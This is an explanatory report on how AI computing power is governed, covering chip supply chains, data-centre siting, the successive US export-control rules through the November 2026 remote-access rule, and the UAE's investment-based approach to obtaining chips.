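# Multilateral and unilateral governance of AI data centres, chips and access to computing power

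## What AI computing consists of, where it is, and who can withhold it

Compute is the computing power used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It comes from AI chips, which are processors designed for AI calculations and installed by the tens of thousands in companies' data centres. A few firms make these chips, most of the chips end up in the United States, and governments now treat them as strategic goods. Compute governance is the set of rules on where data centres are built, who may buy chips and who may use them. A rule is unilateral when one state decides it alone, as the United States does with its export licences, and multilateral when many states agree on it and it binds or guides them all. Proposals range from export licences and investment deals to clubs of allies, inspection treaties, jointly owned computing centres and a global fund for poorer countries. They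 differ on who should decide, but all rely on the same physical facts about chips, factories and electricity.

### From chip to cluster

Training a model means running an enormous number of calculations, mostly multiplications and additions, over a large body of data. One chip would take too long, so developers divide the work among thousands. These chips must constantly exchange results, so fast network links join them into a training cluster that works as one computer. The same hardware can later run the finished model for users, which engineers call inference.

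A cluster needs a building that can supply a lot of power to each rack and remove the heat it produces. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes the standard rack from Nvidia, the leading chip designer, as a cabinet a little over two metres tall that holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water. Large chillers outside the building then release it.

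The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, shows how quickly an AI data centre can be built. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, land clearing began in February 2025, and some 110,000 Nvidia processors were running by October. To get power quickly, the owner, SpaceXAI, put gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because approval came faster there. By June 2026 the site had cost $35.8 billion and had an estimated 1.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit that lets analysts add up chips of different makes. One H100-equivalent is the peak performance of a single Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. Epoch AI put the site at 1.475 million H100-equivalents and 1,246 megawatts by November 2026. It calculates that the record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

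Electricity is the biggest factor in where companies build AI data centres. Epoch AI expects American AI data centres to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5 per cent of average power generation in the United States, 2.5 per cent in China, 25 per cent in Japan, 50 per cent in France and 90 per cent in the United Kingdom. Japan, France and the United Kingdom can host a few very large sites, but they would need a great deal of new generation to build on the American scale.

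Distance from the customer hardly matters. A signal from Texas reaches Tokyo in about 50 milliseconds, while a model needs about ten seconds to write a thousand-word reply. A company can therefore put its chips wherever it finds power and serve users on another continent.

### The supply chain

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in the United States and Huawei in China design AI chips. By the end of 2025, Nvidia's designs supplied over 66 per cent of the AI computing capacity in use, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. The American companies send their designs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which fabricates nearly all the world's leading AI chips, most of them in Taiwan. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which etch features smaller than a virus onto silicon. ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that makes these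 machines.

A processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which feeds it data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of this memory, and TSMC then joins it to the processor in a step called advanced packaging. The memory is now the scarcest and most expensive part of the chip, accounting for about two-thirds of component cost by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that packaging was the bottleneck in early 2025 and that memory has since replaced it, which the group expects to last through 2027. The four American designers took nearly all the memory supply in the second half of 2025, after new US controls had closed the Chinese market to the memory makers.

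Manufacturers then build the finished chips into servers and racks for an operator, often a cloud company that rents out computing over a network. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Many of the best-known AI developers rent computing from these companies, and Epoch AI notes that most developers of the most advanced models do not own the chips they use.

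Huawei is largely outside this chain. US controls cut it off from TSMC, so its Ascend chips are made in separate factories. They made up roughly 6 per cent of AI chips in 2025, but their share of computing power is smaller. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026.

The power to withhold chips lies with the governments that have jurisdiction over these firms: the United States for most of the designers, the Netherlands for lithography, Taiwan for fabrication, and South Korea for most of the memory. No government controls the whole supply chain. *The Compute Hierarchy* (Ereli, 2026) applies to this chain the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's argument that whoever is at the hub of a network can both watch what passes through it and cut others off. The American think tank CNAS (2026) argues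 that the chip shortage gives Washington more leverage. During a shortage, a refused buyer can't find spare stock elsewhere, and the seller has other customers waiting.

### Four properties, and how to count a chip

Sastry, Heim and colleagues make the standard case for governing AI through its hardware in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argue that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or skilled people, the other things a developer needs, because of its detectability, excludability, quantifiability and concentrated supply chain. They rate compute high on all four properties, and data, algorithms and talent medium or low on each. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and each property has limits.

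Large AI data centres can be detected because thousands of chips need a large building, a matching power supply and rows of outdoor chillers. Epoch AI has used satellite images, permits and knowledge of how such sites are built to estimate the power and computing capacity of 99 AI data centres. Outsiders cannot tell from the images whose work runs inside, and Epoch AI concedes that they often do not know for sure.

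A good is excludable if someone can keep others from using it. Anyone can copy a paper or a piece of code at almost no cost, and the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. But while one user occupies a chip, another cannot use it, and Sastry and colleagues point out that whoever possesses a chip can stop everyone else from using it by unplugging it. This helps the holder more than the exporting state. A government that licenses exports has the most control before the chip leaves the country, and afterwards it depends on the operator's cooperation or on some legal or technical hold over the operator.

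The market is concentrated now, but Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that this could change. They also acknowledge that some dangerous systems may need little compute, and that better algorithms may reduce the compute needed for a given ability. A finished model also runs on far less hardware than was needed to train it. The case for controlling compute is therefore strong for training the largest models, but much weaker for the use of models once copies are circulating.

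Quantifiability is the property on which export rules lean most directly. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, rewrote its entry for advanced chips in Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The technical notes to that entry define total processing performance, or TPP:

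TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits with which the chip represents each number, and by convention one multiplication plus one addition counts as two operations. For the H100 one can work the figure out from Epoch AI's numbers for Colossus 2 in mid-2026. The site could perform 2.20 × 10²¹ operations per second on 8-bit numbers and equalled 1.112 million H100s. Dividing the operations by the number of chips gives about 1,980 trillion operations per second for one H100. Then:

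1,980 × 8 ≈ 15,800, or about 16,000 TPP

With 16-bit numbers the chip performs roughly half as many operations, 990 trillion a second, and 990 × 16 gives the same result. The rules multiply by bit length so that an exporter cannot lower the figure by quoting the chip's speed at a different precision. Under the US rules, which CustomsMobile reproduces, a licence applicant adds up the TPP of every chip in a shipment, so a thousand H100s come to about 15.8 million.

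TPP does not capture everything that affects what a chip can do in practice. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cautions that operations per second leave out memory and software. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, measured by an index that also includes memory and the links between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

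### Where the chips are

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, at Oxford, made the first attempt at a world map of AI computing in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024). They used the websites and customer pages of six large cloud companies, three American (Amazon, Microsoft, Google) and three Chinese (Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent), to list every "cloud region" the companies offered as of October 2023. A cloud region is a group of linked data centres that customers can choose as the place to run their work. They found 187 regions in 39 countries and recorded which of five Nvidia chips customers could rent in each. They then interviewed ten experts to help interpret the pattern.

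Thirty of the 39 countries offered at least one of the chips. Seventeen had the A100 or the H100, which are suited to training AI models, and the study calls these countries the Compute North. Thirteen had only the V100, a 2017 chip more useful for running trained models, and form the Compute South. Most of the world's countries had no AI chips to rent from these companies and form the Compute Desert. In 2023 this group included the United Arab Emirates.

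China had more regions with AI chips than the United States, 27 against 22, but none of the Chinese regions offered the H100, while eight American regions and one in the Netherlands did. Export controls explain the H100's absence from the Chinese regions, but not why so many other countries had old chips. The study suggests that this is because new chips reach American sites first and early demand drew later investment to the same places.

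Lehdonvirta and colleagues acknowledge that their method counts a region with a few hundred chips the same as one with fifty thousand. They also left out Google's own chips and the private clusters of companies such as Meta. Their interviewees thought that measuring actual quantities would show a larger American lead, and later counts have confirmed this.

Those counts measure different things. In May 2025 Epoch AI compared countries by the performance of the known large clusters located in them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* counts chips by the company that bought them. The newest estimate, published in October 2026, covers where chips have gone since 2022 and is based on customs records and Chinese production data.

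| What the measure counts | Period | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud regions with AI chips (Lehdonvirta and colleagues) | October 2023 | 22 of 101 | 27 of 101 |
| Performance of large clusters, by location (Epoch AI) | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
| Compute, by nationality of owner (Epoch AI and Epoch AI) | end of 2025 | 71% (five companies alone) | just over 5% |
| Compute, by country of destination (Epoch AI) | since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |

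The American share is nearly the same in the last three rows, while the Chinese share depends much more on the definition. The Chinese ownership figure omits smuggled chips, which may partly explain why it is so low, and none of the four rows counts chips abroad that Chinese companies merely rent. ChinaTalk tried to count all the chips China can use, whether bought legally, smuggled in, made domestically or used remotely in other countries. Two of its writers made separate estimates, one by adding up supply and the other by inferring demand from the models that Chinese firms train and run, and both arrived at roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million. If the two figures refer to about the same date, China can use about a sixth of the world's AI compute, though ChinaTalk is confident only in the order of magnitude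 of its estimate.

Individual sites differ even more than national totals. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 per cent of the group's figure for Colossus 2. It draws 170 megawatts and provides well under half as much computing per unit of electricity as Colossus 2. Maps of AI computing can go out of date quickly, as Malaysia shows. The Oxford census found one cloud region there, with only V100s. By late 2026, Epoch AI's list of the world's large AI data centres included two Malaysian sites, one of them in Johor Bahru.

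### Three separate decisions

"Access to compute" covers three decisions made by different parties. The company building a data centre and the government that grants it land, permits and power decide where it goes. The manufacturer and the states that license its exports control the supply of chips. The operator decides who gets remote access, which means using chips over a network without owning or holding them, and it contracts with customers it may never meet.

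The three can be completely separate. SpaceXAI owns the chips in Colossus 1, an older site in Memphis, but the AI developer Anthropic has had access to all its capacity since an agreement in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. When the separation crosses borders, it has political consequences. A country may attract a data centre but have little say over who uses it, and other states' laws may also apply to the building. An exporting state may refuse chips to a country whose companies then rent the same chips in another country. "US export controls restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it", the investor Stephen Wu says in The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026). He gives the example of a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, that complies fully with the American rules while its customer works from Shenzhen.

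## Control by one state: the case for US export controls and how they work

The United States has restricted exports of AI chips since October 2022, and it alone decides which foreign buyers need a licence and which applications to refuse. SIA (2024), the American chip makers' association, described the first rules as "unilateral (i.e., U.S.-only)". The US government has rewritten them several times. The latest version took effect on 19 November 2026 and targets arrangements like the one in Johor, in which a company in China rents chips it could not have bought.

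### The case for acting alone

Supporters of the controls start from the premise that more compute produces more capable AI. Egan (2025), of CNAS, argues in *Global Compute and National Security* that the country with the most compute can train the strongest systems, deploy them on the largest scale and run the most experiments, and that the results feed into the next systems. On this view, a lead tends to grow. Egan agrees with Sastry and colleagues that hardware is easier to control than know-how. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model just over four months after OpenAI's o1 and roughly matched its performance.

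DeepSeek built R1 with far less compute than Western developers used for comparable models, which also looks like evidence against the controls. Egan responds that matching an existing model takes less compute than surpassing it. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months, so after two years a developer needs only an eighth as much to match an older model, but each advance beyond the best existing model still takes more compute than the last. If that is right, chip controls delay a rival more than they stop it, and their value depends on how the leader uses the extra time.

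Officials have mostly justified the controls on security grounds. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and mass surveillance among the dangers behind the January 2025 rules. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said the aim was to keep the sites that train the most advanced models in the United States and closely allied countries. The case for the earlier rules focused more narrowly on China's armed forces. According to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023), BIS wanted to keep China from obtaining chips for military AI and the equipment to make chips for new weapons.

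Some supporters also argue that a lead gives developers time for safety testing. If two rivals are level, neither can pause to test a dangerous system without letting the other pass, but a developer that is a year ahead can take some months for testing and still be in front. This argument depends on the leader choosing to use its lead for testing. The export rules do not require American developers to do so, and they could instead use the time to move further ahead.

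Speed is another reason not to wait for other countries. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS issue a binding rule without first publishing a proposal or inviting comment. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that China could buy a chip that had been off limits, and the rule allowing the sales was in force by 15 January 2026. The November 2026 rule took effect three days after its release. A treaty could take years, and a government that wanted to keep selling could hold it up.

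A state can act without the consent of others only at the bottlenecks it controls, and some of the machines that make AI chips come from the Netherlands and Japan. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* describes Senate proposals to compel both countries to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. Egan warns that relying too much on restriction could alienate allies and encourage them to look for chips elsewhere. She would keep the largest training sites in the United States and its closest allies, and supply other partners with compute at the next level down.

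### How an American licence rule reaches a chip made in Taiwan

A licence rule that covered only goods leaving American ports would miss most AI chips, because TSMC makes them in Taiwan. US export law therefore claims jurisdiction over an item in four situations, which Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing* sets out:

- The item is of US origin, wherever it is now.
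- Someone exports it from the United States.
- It is foreign-made but contains a minimum share of American content, normally 25 per cent, or 10 per cent for sanctioned destinations.
- It is foreign-made but is the "direct product" of certain American technology or production equipment.

The last of these, the foreign direct product rule, reaches furthest. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that it can cover a product that has no American parts and never passes through the United States, if engineers designed the product with American software or the factory used equipment of American design. A chip also stays under US jurisdiction after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server. The law covers "reexports" from one foreign country to another and "transfers" within a country, so a licence requirement can apply to the second or third owner as well as the first.

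Two penalties from 2026 show how BIS applies these controls. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) reports that the German company Bosch agreed to pay about $36 million for selling Huawei about $72 million worth of sensors and automotive software without a licence. Bosch made the goods outside the United States, and the sensors were of a kind found in phones and cars. Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million, twice the value of the goods, after it sent machines to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to China.

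Once BIS has jurisdiction, it asks where the item is going and who will use it. It sorts countries into lettered groups. The most important here is D:5, which covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS then reviews each licence application under a presumption of approval, case by case, or under a presumption of denial, which comes close to a ban. Many of BIS's changes since 2022 have moved chips, countries and companies from one kind of review to another.

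### The rules of 2022 and 2023

The October 2022 rule added advanced AI chips, and computers that contain them, to the list of controlled goods. As Converge Digest's *Summary of New US Multilateral Controls* records, the rule also required licences for items going into Chinese supercomputers and chip factories, and extended US jurisdiction over foreign-made items for these uses. The United States made the decision alone, although the summary's title describes the controls as multilateral.

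The 2022 rule identified chips partly by interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with others. A designer could keep a fast chip outside the rule by reducing this bandwidth. In October 2023 BIS dropped the bandwidth test and set a threshold of 4,800 TPP. The H100, at about 15,800 TPP, has more than three times the threshold.

A buyer could still have combined many smaller chips, each with a TPP below 4,800. To prevent this, BIS added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 falls into the top category if its performance density is 5.92 or more. For a chip with a TPP of exactly 1,600, that means an area of about 270 square millimetres or less. A second category covers chips with a somewhat lower TPP or performance density.

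The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement from China to more than forty destinations, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). Licences for most destinations outside the embargoed group, such as Kazakhstan and Vietnam, were likely to be approved. BIS was more worried that chips would be re-exported from these countries than about how the countries themselves would use them. For the same reason, it required a licence anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent company was headquartered in an embargoed country or Macau. A Chinese company could therefore no longer avoid the rule by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore.

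Chinese companies could still rent computing power. In *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, a ChinaTalk discussion from January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel called ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. He also estimated that Malaysia had been adding around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, much of it for Chinese companies, and that Meta had about that much worldwide at the start of 2024. US officials no longer thought controls on China alone were enough.

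### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

In its last week, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions based on how much the US government trusted the buyer. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) lists the top tier as the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten members of the European Union. The other 17 EU members, including Poland and Portugal, were in the middle tier with most of the world, and embargoed countries were in the bottom tier. The framework also set national caps, which TechRepublic's *US Chip Export Rule Proposes Limits to Thwart Chinese GPUs* gives in numbers of advanced chips.

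| Buyer | Limit under the Diffusion Rule |
|---|---|
| Companies based in the top tier, buying for use there | None |
| Small buyers in the middle tier | 26.9 million TPP a year each, about 1,700 chips, without a licence |
| A middle-tier country as a whole | About 50,000 chips, or double if its government signed an arrangement with Washington |
| An approved operator based in the middle tier | Up to 320,000 chips through 2027 |
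| An approved global operator based in the top tier | At least 75% of its chips in top-tier countries and no more than 7% in any other single country |
| Buyers in embargoed countries | Presumption of denial |

American global operators also had to keep at least half of their chips in the United States. A company with a million chips would have had to keep at least 500,000 there and could have placed no more than 70,000 in Malaysia, for example. Morrison Foerster notes that the allowances for approved national operators were one generation behind what BIS thought necessary to train the most advanced models with both military and civilian uses. The aim was to let middle-tier countries have useful amounts of AI computing without hosting the largest training runs.

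The rule was also the first to control model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It covered models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, except those whose weights anyone can download.

Technology companies had objected before they saw the text. SIIA's *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework* (2024), an industry letter to the White House, warned that worldwide limits would alienate partners, slow growth in emerging economies and give China an opening in those markets. EU officials feared for the EU's own supply. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May BIS announced that it would repeal the rule and told its officials not to enforce it.

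The announcement left some exporters unsure whether the 2023 restriction on Chinese-owned companies abroad still applied, because the Diffusion Rule had moved it to another part of the regulations. A year later, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the restriction was still in force.

### January 2026: H200s for China, with a volume condition

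The next change loosened the controls on China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips to China and Macau. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000, its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second and it was already on sale in the United States.

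Under the volume condition, the total TPP of each chip model shipped to China and Macau may not exceed 50 per cent of the total shipped to customers for use in the United States, counted from the model's American launch to the date of the application. If American customers had received a million H200s, China could receive at most 500,000, or a third of the two countries' combined total. The ceiling rises as American customers buy more, so the condition limits China's share of each model but not the total computing power it can acquire.

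The exporter must also show that the sale will not delay any American order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users. The Chinese buyer may not be a military user, must screen its own customers, and must disclose remote users connected with China or seven other listed places. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, and the testing must take place on US territory, so a chip made in Taiwan has to come to the United States before it can go to China. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) points out that Washington simultaneously raised tariffs on chips covered by the same performance thresholds.

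The new policy applies only to exports from the United States to users inside China and Macau. Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere still face a presumption of denial, so under the written rules a Chinese company has a better chance of getting H200s in Shenzhen than in Singapore.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, argued that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". This is hard to reconcile with the earlier case for the controls. If compute decides who leads, selling China half as many H200s as American customers receive is a large concession. The sales make more sense if the main danger is that Chinese developers stop depending on American chips altogether. The two views lead to opposite policies on the same chip, and the January rule is a compromise that allows sales but limits the quantity.

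### The draft of March 2026

Washington still had no replacement for the Diffusion Rule. In early March 2026 Reuters obtained a draft, which it described in The Indian Express' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*. The draft applied to allies as well as other countries, and its conditions became heavier with the size of the installation:

- Even installations of fewer than 1,000 chips could need a licence. To qualify for an exemption, the exporter had to monitor the chips and the buyer had to use software that kept them from joining a larger cluster.
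- Foreign companies that wanted up to 100,000 chips needed assurances from their government to the US government.
- Installations of up to 200,000 chips could also require visits by US export control officials.
- For 200,000 chips or more, officials considered requiring the foreign country to invest in American AI data centres or give security guarantees.

The Biden rule had let close allies buy chips without limit, but under the draft a British or Japanese company would have needed its government's help to build a large data centre. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on 13 March. A US official told reporters that it "was always a draft", according to CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*. A former official thought the withdrawal reflected disagreement inside the administration.

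### The rule of November 2026

BIS released the replacement, an interim final rule called "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", on 16 November 2026. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text, which is unusual for an export rule. The rule calls AI "Super Intelligence" (SI), the US government's name for it since 2026. The term implies no particular level of capability.

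The rule's data-centre control covers the supply of advanced AI chips or servers to data centres anywhere in the world. The supplier needs a licence if it knows that the site provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing to or for a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 countries in group D:5. BIS reviews these licence applications case by case.

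With the H100's TPP of about 15,800, the threshold comes to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

If the H100 is rounded to 16,000 TPP, the limit is 750 chips, the figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from TechCrunch. That is about 1/2,000 of the capacity of Colossus 2. Even at their theoretical peak of 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second each, 750 H100s would need more than four years to perform the 10²⁶ operations at which the Diffusion Rule began to control a model. A Chinese company can still rent enough computing power abroad to run a service or train a modest model without triggering the new control, but not enough to train one of the largest models.

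A company can't avoid the limit by spreading its work over several buildings, because the rule adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", sites that share computing resources or workloads through a physical or digital connection. A Shenzhen company that rents 500 H100s at one site and 300 at a linked one uses about 12.6 million TPP and is over the limit. It is less clear how the rule treats several Chinese customers at the same site. Katten describes a threshold for computing provided to "a" company, while Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) refers to companies in the plural.

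The control also covers intermediaries, meaning customers outside the restricted countries that train models for a company inside them or supply it with models. BIS also stated that an older control already covered any data centre where a restricted company bought the chips or remotely used more than half the computing power. According to Holland & Knight, BIS maintains that the older text always meant this and advises companies that read it differently to report themselves. Some rentals that operators believed were lawful may therefore have been violations even before November.

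Chip suppliers must obtain information about how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide it, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. BIS thus gets private companies to collect information that it could not easily gather abroad itself.

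The obligation continues after delivery. If a data centre later starts to rent more than the threshold to a Chinese company, the change counts as a new transfer of the chips under the rule, and the operator needs permission. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman, had argued that physical export controls did not cover remote access, and the House of Representatives had passed his bill to add it. BIS instead brought renting under a law about goods by making the continued use of American chips depend on who uses them.

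Data centres that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to obtain a licence. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that this applies to sites providing a "significant volume" of computing, which the rule does not define, though 12 million TPP would be a reasonable guess. Computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, is exempt if the supplier files a report. Systems that generate text, images or software don't qualify. Katten warns that the rule's preamble seems to contradict the exemption by requiring a licence after 90 days even for recommender systems.

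Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to five more countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil), where BIS sees a higher risk that someone will divert the chips to China. According to the National Law Review (2026), BIS will consider each country's own export controls and its cooperation on enforcement, along with US security and foreign policy. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports each month on the parties, the products, their TPP and the quantities. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Johor without a licence, but a Malaysian company there needs one for the same chips. The Secretary of Commerce can add further countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

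The rule also makes it harder for a company under Chinese control to order advanced chips it has designed from a foreign factory. Factories and packaging firms need a licence to ship certain advanced chips unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer qualifies as "authorized". Holland & Knight point out that designers from many friendly countries, notably Israel, cannot qualify and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

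The same text formally repeals the Diffusion Rule, removing its country tiers, caps and control on model weights, none of which BIS had ever enforced. The general licence map returns roughly to its 2023 form, with the five new countries added and separate terms for the United Arab Emirates. BIS kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule for AI chips, without which the new control would not reach most of the hardware in foreign data centres.

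The resulting burden on an ordinary European data centre is much lighter than the one the Diffusion Rule's ceilings or the March draft would have placed on many countries. Katten's lawyers expect that such sites will keep buying American chips for ordinary customers, and that most of the new work will be checking who those customers are.

### Security measure or bargaining chip?

Many critics of the controls accept the security case against China but object to how Washington uses the same power over its allies. Saif Khan, a former Biden official at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, said the March draft could help stop diversion to China and make the largest AI sites more secure. But he called its licence requirements "overly broad" because they applied everywhere, and saw a risk that the administration would use them as leverage in negotiations with allies.

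The Commerce Department replied that it would not return to the Biden framework, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". It said it was committed to secure exports of American technology and was discussing how to formalise the approach it had taken in its agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The reply addressed red tape, which Khan had not complained about. Both countries had agreed to invest in the United States, so by naming their agreements as the model, the department came close to confirming that access to chips would depend partly on investment.

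The draft included real security measures, since government assurances, site visits and software that prevents clustering all make diversion harder. But investing in an American data centre does not protect chips in Warsaw or Seoul. The investment may keep more of the world's compute in the United States, as the Diffusion Rule also tried to do, but in that case the ally is paying for America's lead as well as its own supply.

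Lawyers who advise exporters have noticed the same tendency. In *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, Jenner & Block expected the restrictions replacing the rule to give Washington leverage in trade talks. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) finds that the government increasingly used export controls for foreign policy rather than mainly for national security.

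The objection is weaker against the November rule than against the draft because the rule has no investment condition and leaves most allies alone. It still applies to the five added countries, whose companies depend on case-by-case decisions in which foreign policy is a factor. The Vanguard USA reports that Commerce will also watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond by restricting imports or adding companies to its blacklist, the Entity List. China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and promised to protect Chinese interests.

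Bargaining can also weaken the controls on China, because Washington weighs trade relations as well as security when deciding how strictly to apply them. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, said in November 2026 that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, may have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with Beijing, and said he understood both sides.

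## Investment and bilateral deals: the sovereign-wealth strategy of the Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, which the Commerce Department treats as models for future chip exports, make no AI chips. They depend on American licences, but can offer capital, land and cheap energy in return. Both use public investment funds and bilateral deals to obtain chips, data centres and shares in AI companies. The UAE has taken this sovereign-wealth strategy furthest.

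Supporters of the strategy argue that a state without a chip industry gains security by becoming part of the leading country's infrastructure. Mohammed Soliman, of the Middle East Institute in Washington, told the business news service EnterpriseAM that the Gulf is deliberately making itself part of America's worldwide computing network. On this view, American cloud companies and the Gulf come to depend on each other, so breaking off the relationship would harm the United States too. Soliman treats sovereignty as a matter of degree. He expects the Gulf to gain more of it through openly available models, abundant energy and careful investment, until no single foreign power can shut it out.

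Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, describes Emirati investment in American data centres, energy systems and chip factories as a long-term strategy that strengthens both countries (Khaleej Times, *US approves advanced AI chip sale to UAE company G42*, 2025).

### What the Gulf has to offer

Energy is the best argument for building in the Gulf, though the UAE does not have the power to spare yet. According to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), the country consumed about 173 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, of which data centres used about 3. One gigawatt of data centres running at full load for a year would use:

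1 GW × 8,760 hours ≈ 8.8 terawatt-hours

That is almost three times what all the country's data centres use now. The planned campus near Abu Dhabi would have a capacity of five gigawatts and use about 44 terawatt-hours a year, a quarter of national electricity consumption.

The UAE is expanding its electricity supply. One $6.1 billion project combines 5.2 gigawatts of solar panels with batteries to deliver one gigawatt around the clock from 2027, and a gas plant at Al Dhafra will add another gigawatt for data centres. State-backed companies plan the power stations, the grid and much of the demand together, while an American developer can wait years for a grid connection. According to The National, this coordination is harder for competitors to copy than the energy itself.

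Location matters less, because distance from the user makes little difference to an AI service, although the Emirati technology group G42 (2025) advertises fast responses for users across the wider region.

### G42, MGX and the campus

G42 builds the UAE's AI data centres, and its subsidiary Core42 runs the cloud business. G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. In 2024, Microsoft said it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The state buys shares in AI companies through an investment fund, MGX.

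In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents attended the unveiling of the first phase of the UAE–US AI Campus. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a partnership between the two governments in which G42 leads a consortium of American companies. The five-gigawatt campus would draw about four times as much power as Colossus 2 did in November 2026. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI with Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

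Stargate's first 200 megawatts are due by the end of 2026. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial?* describes this part as almost finished and cites an executive at a state-owned AI company who says work never stopped during the war with Iran. The campus beyond Stargate is still only planned. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the UAE was redesigning it as a network of smaller, better-protected sites, after Iranian strikes damaged Amazon data centres in March. The redesign would reduce the UAE's cost advantage, because every extra site needs its own grid connection and cooling, and large training runs work best when the chips are close together.

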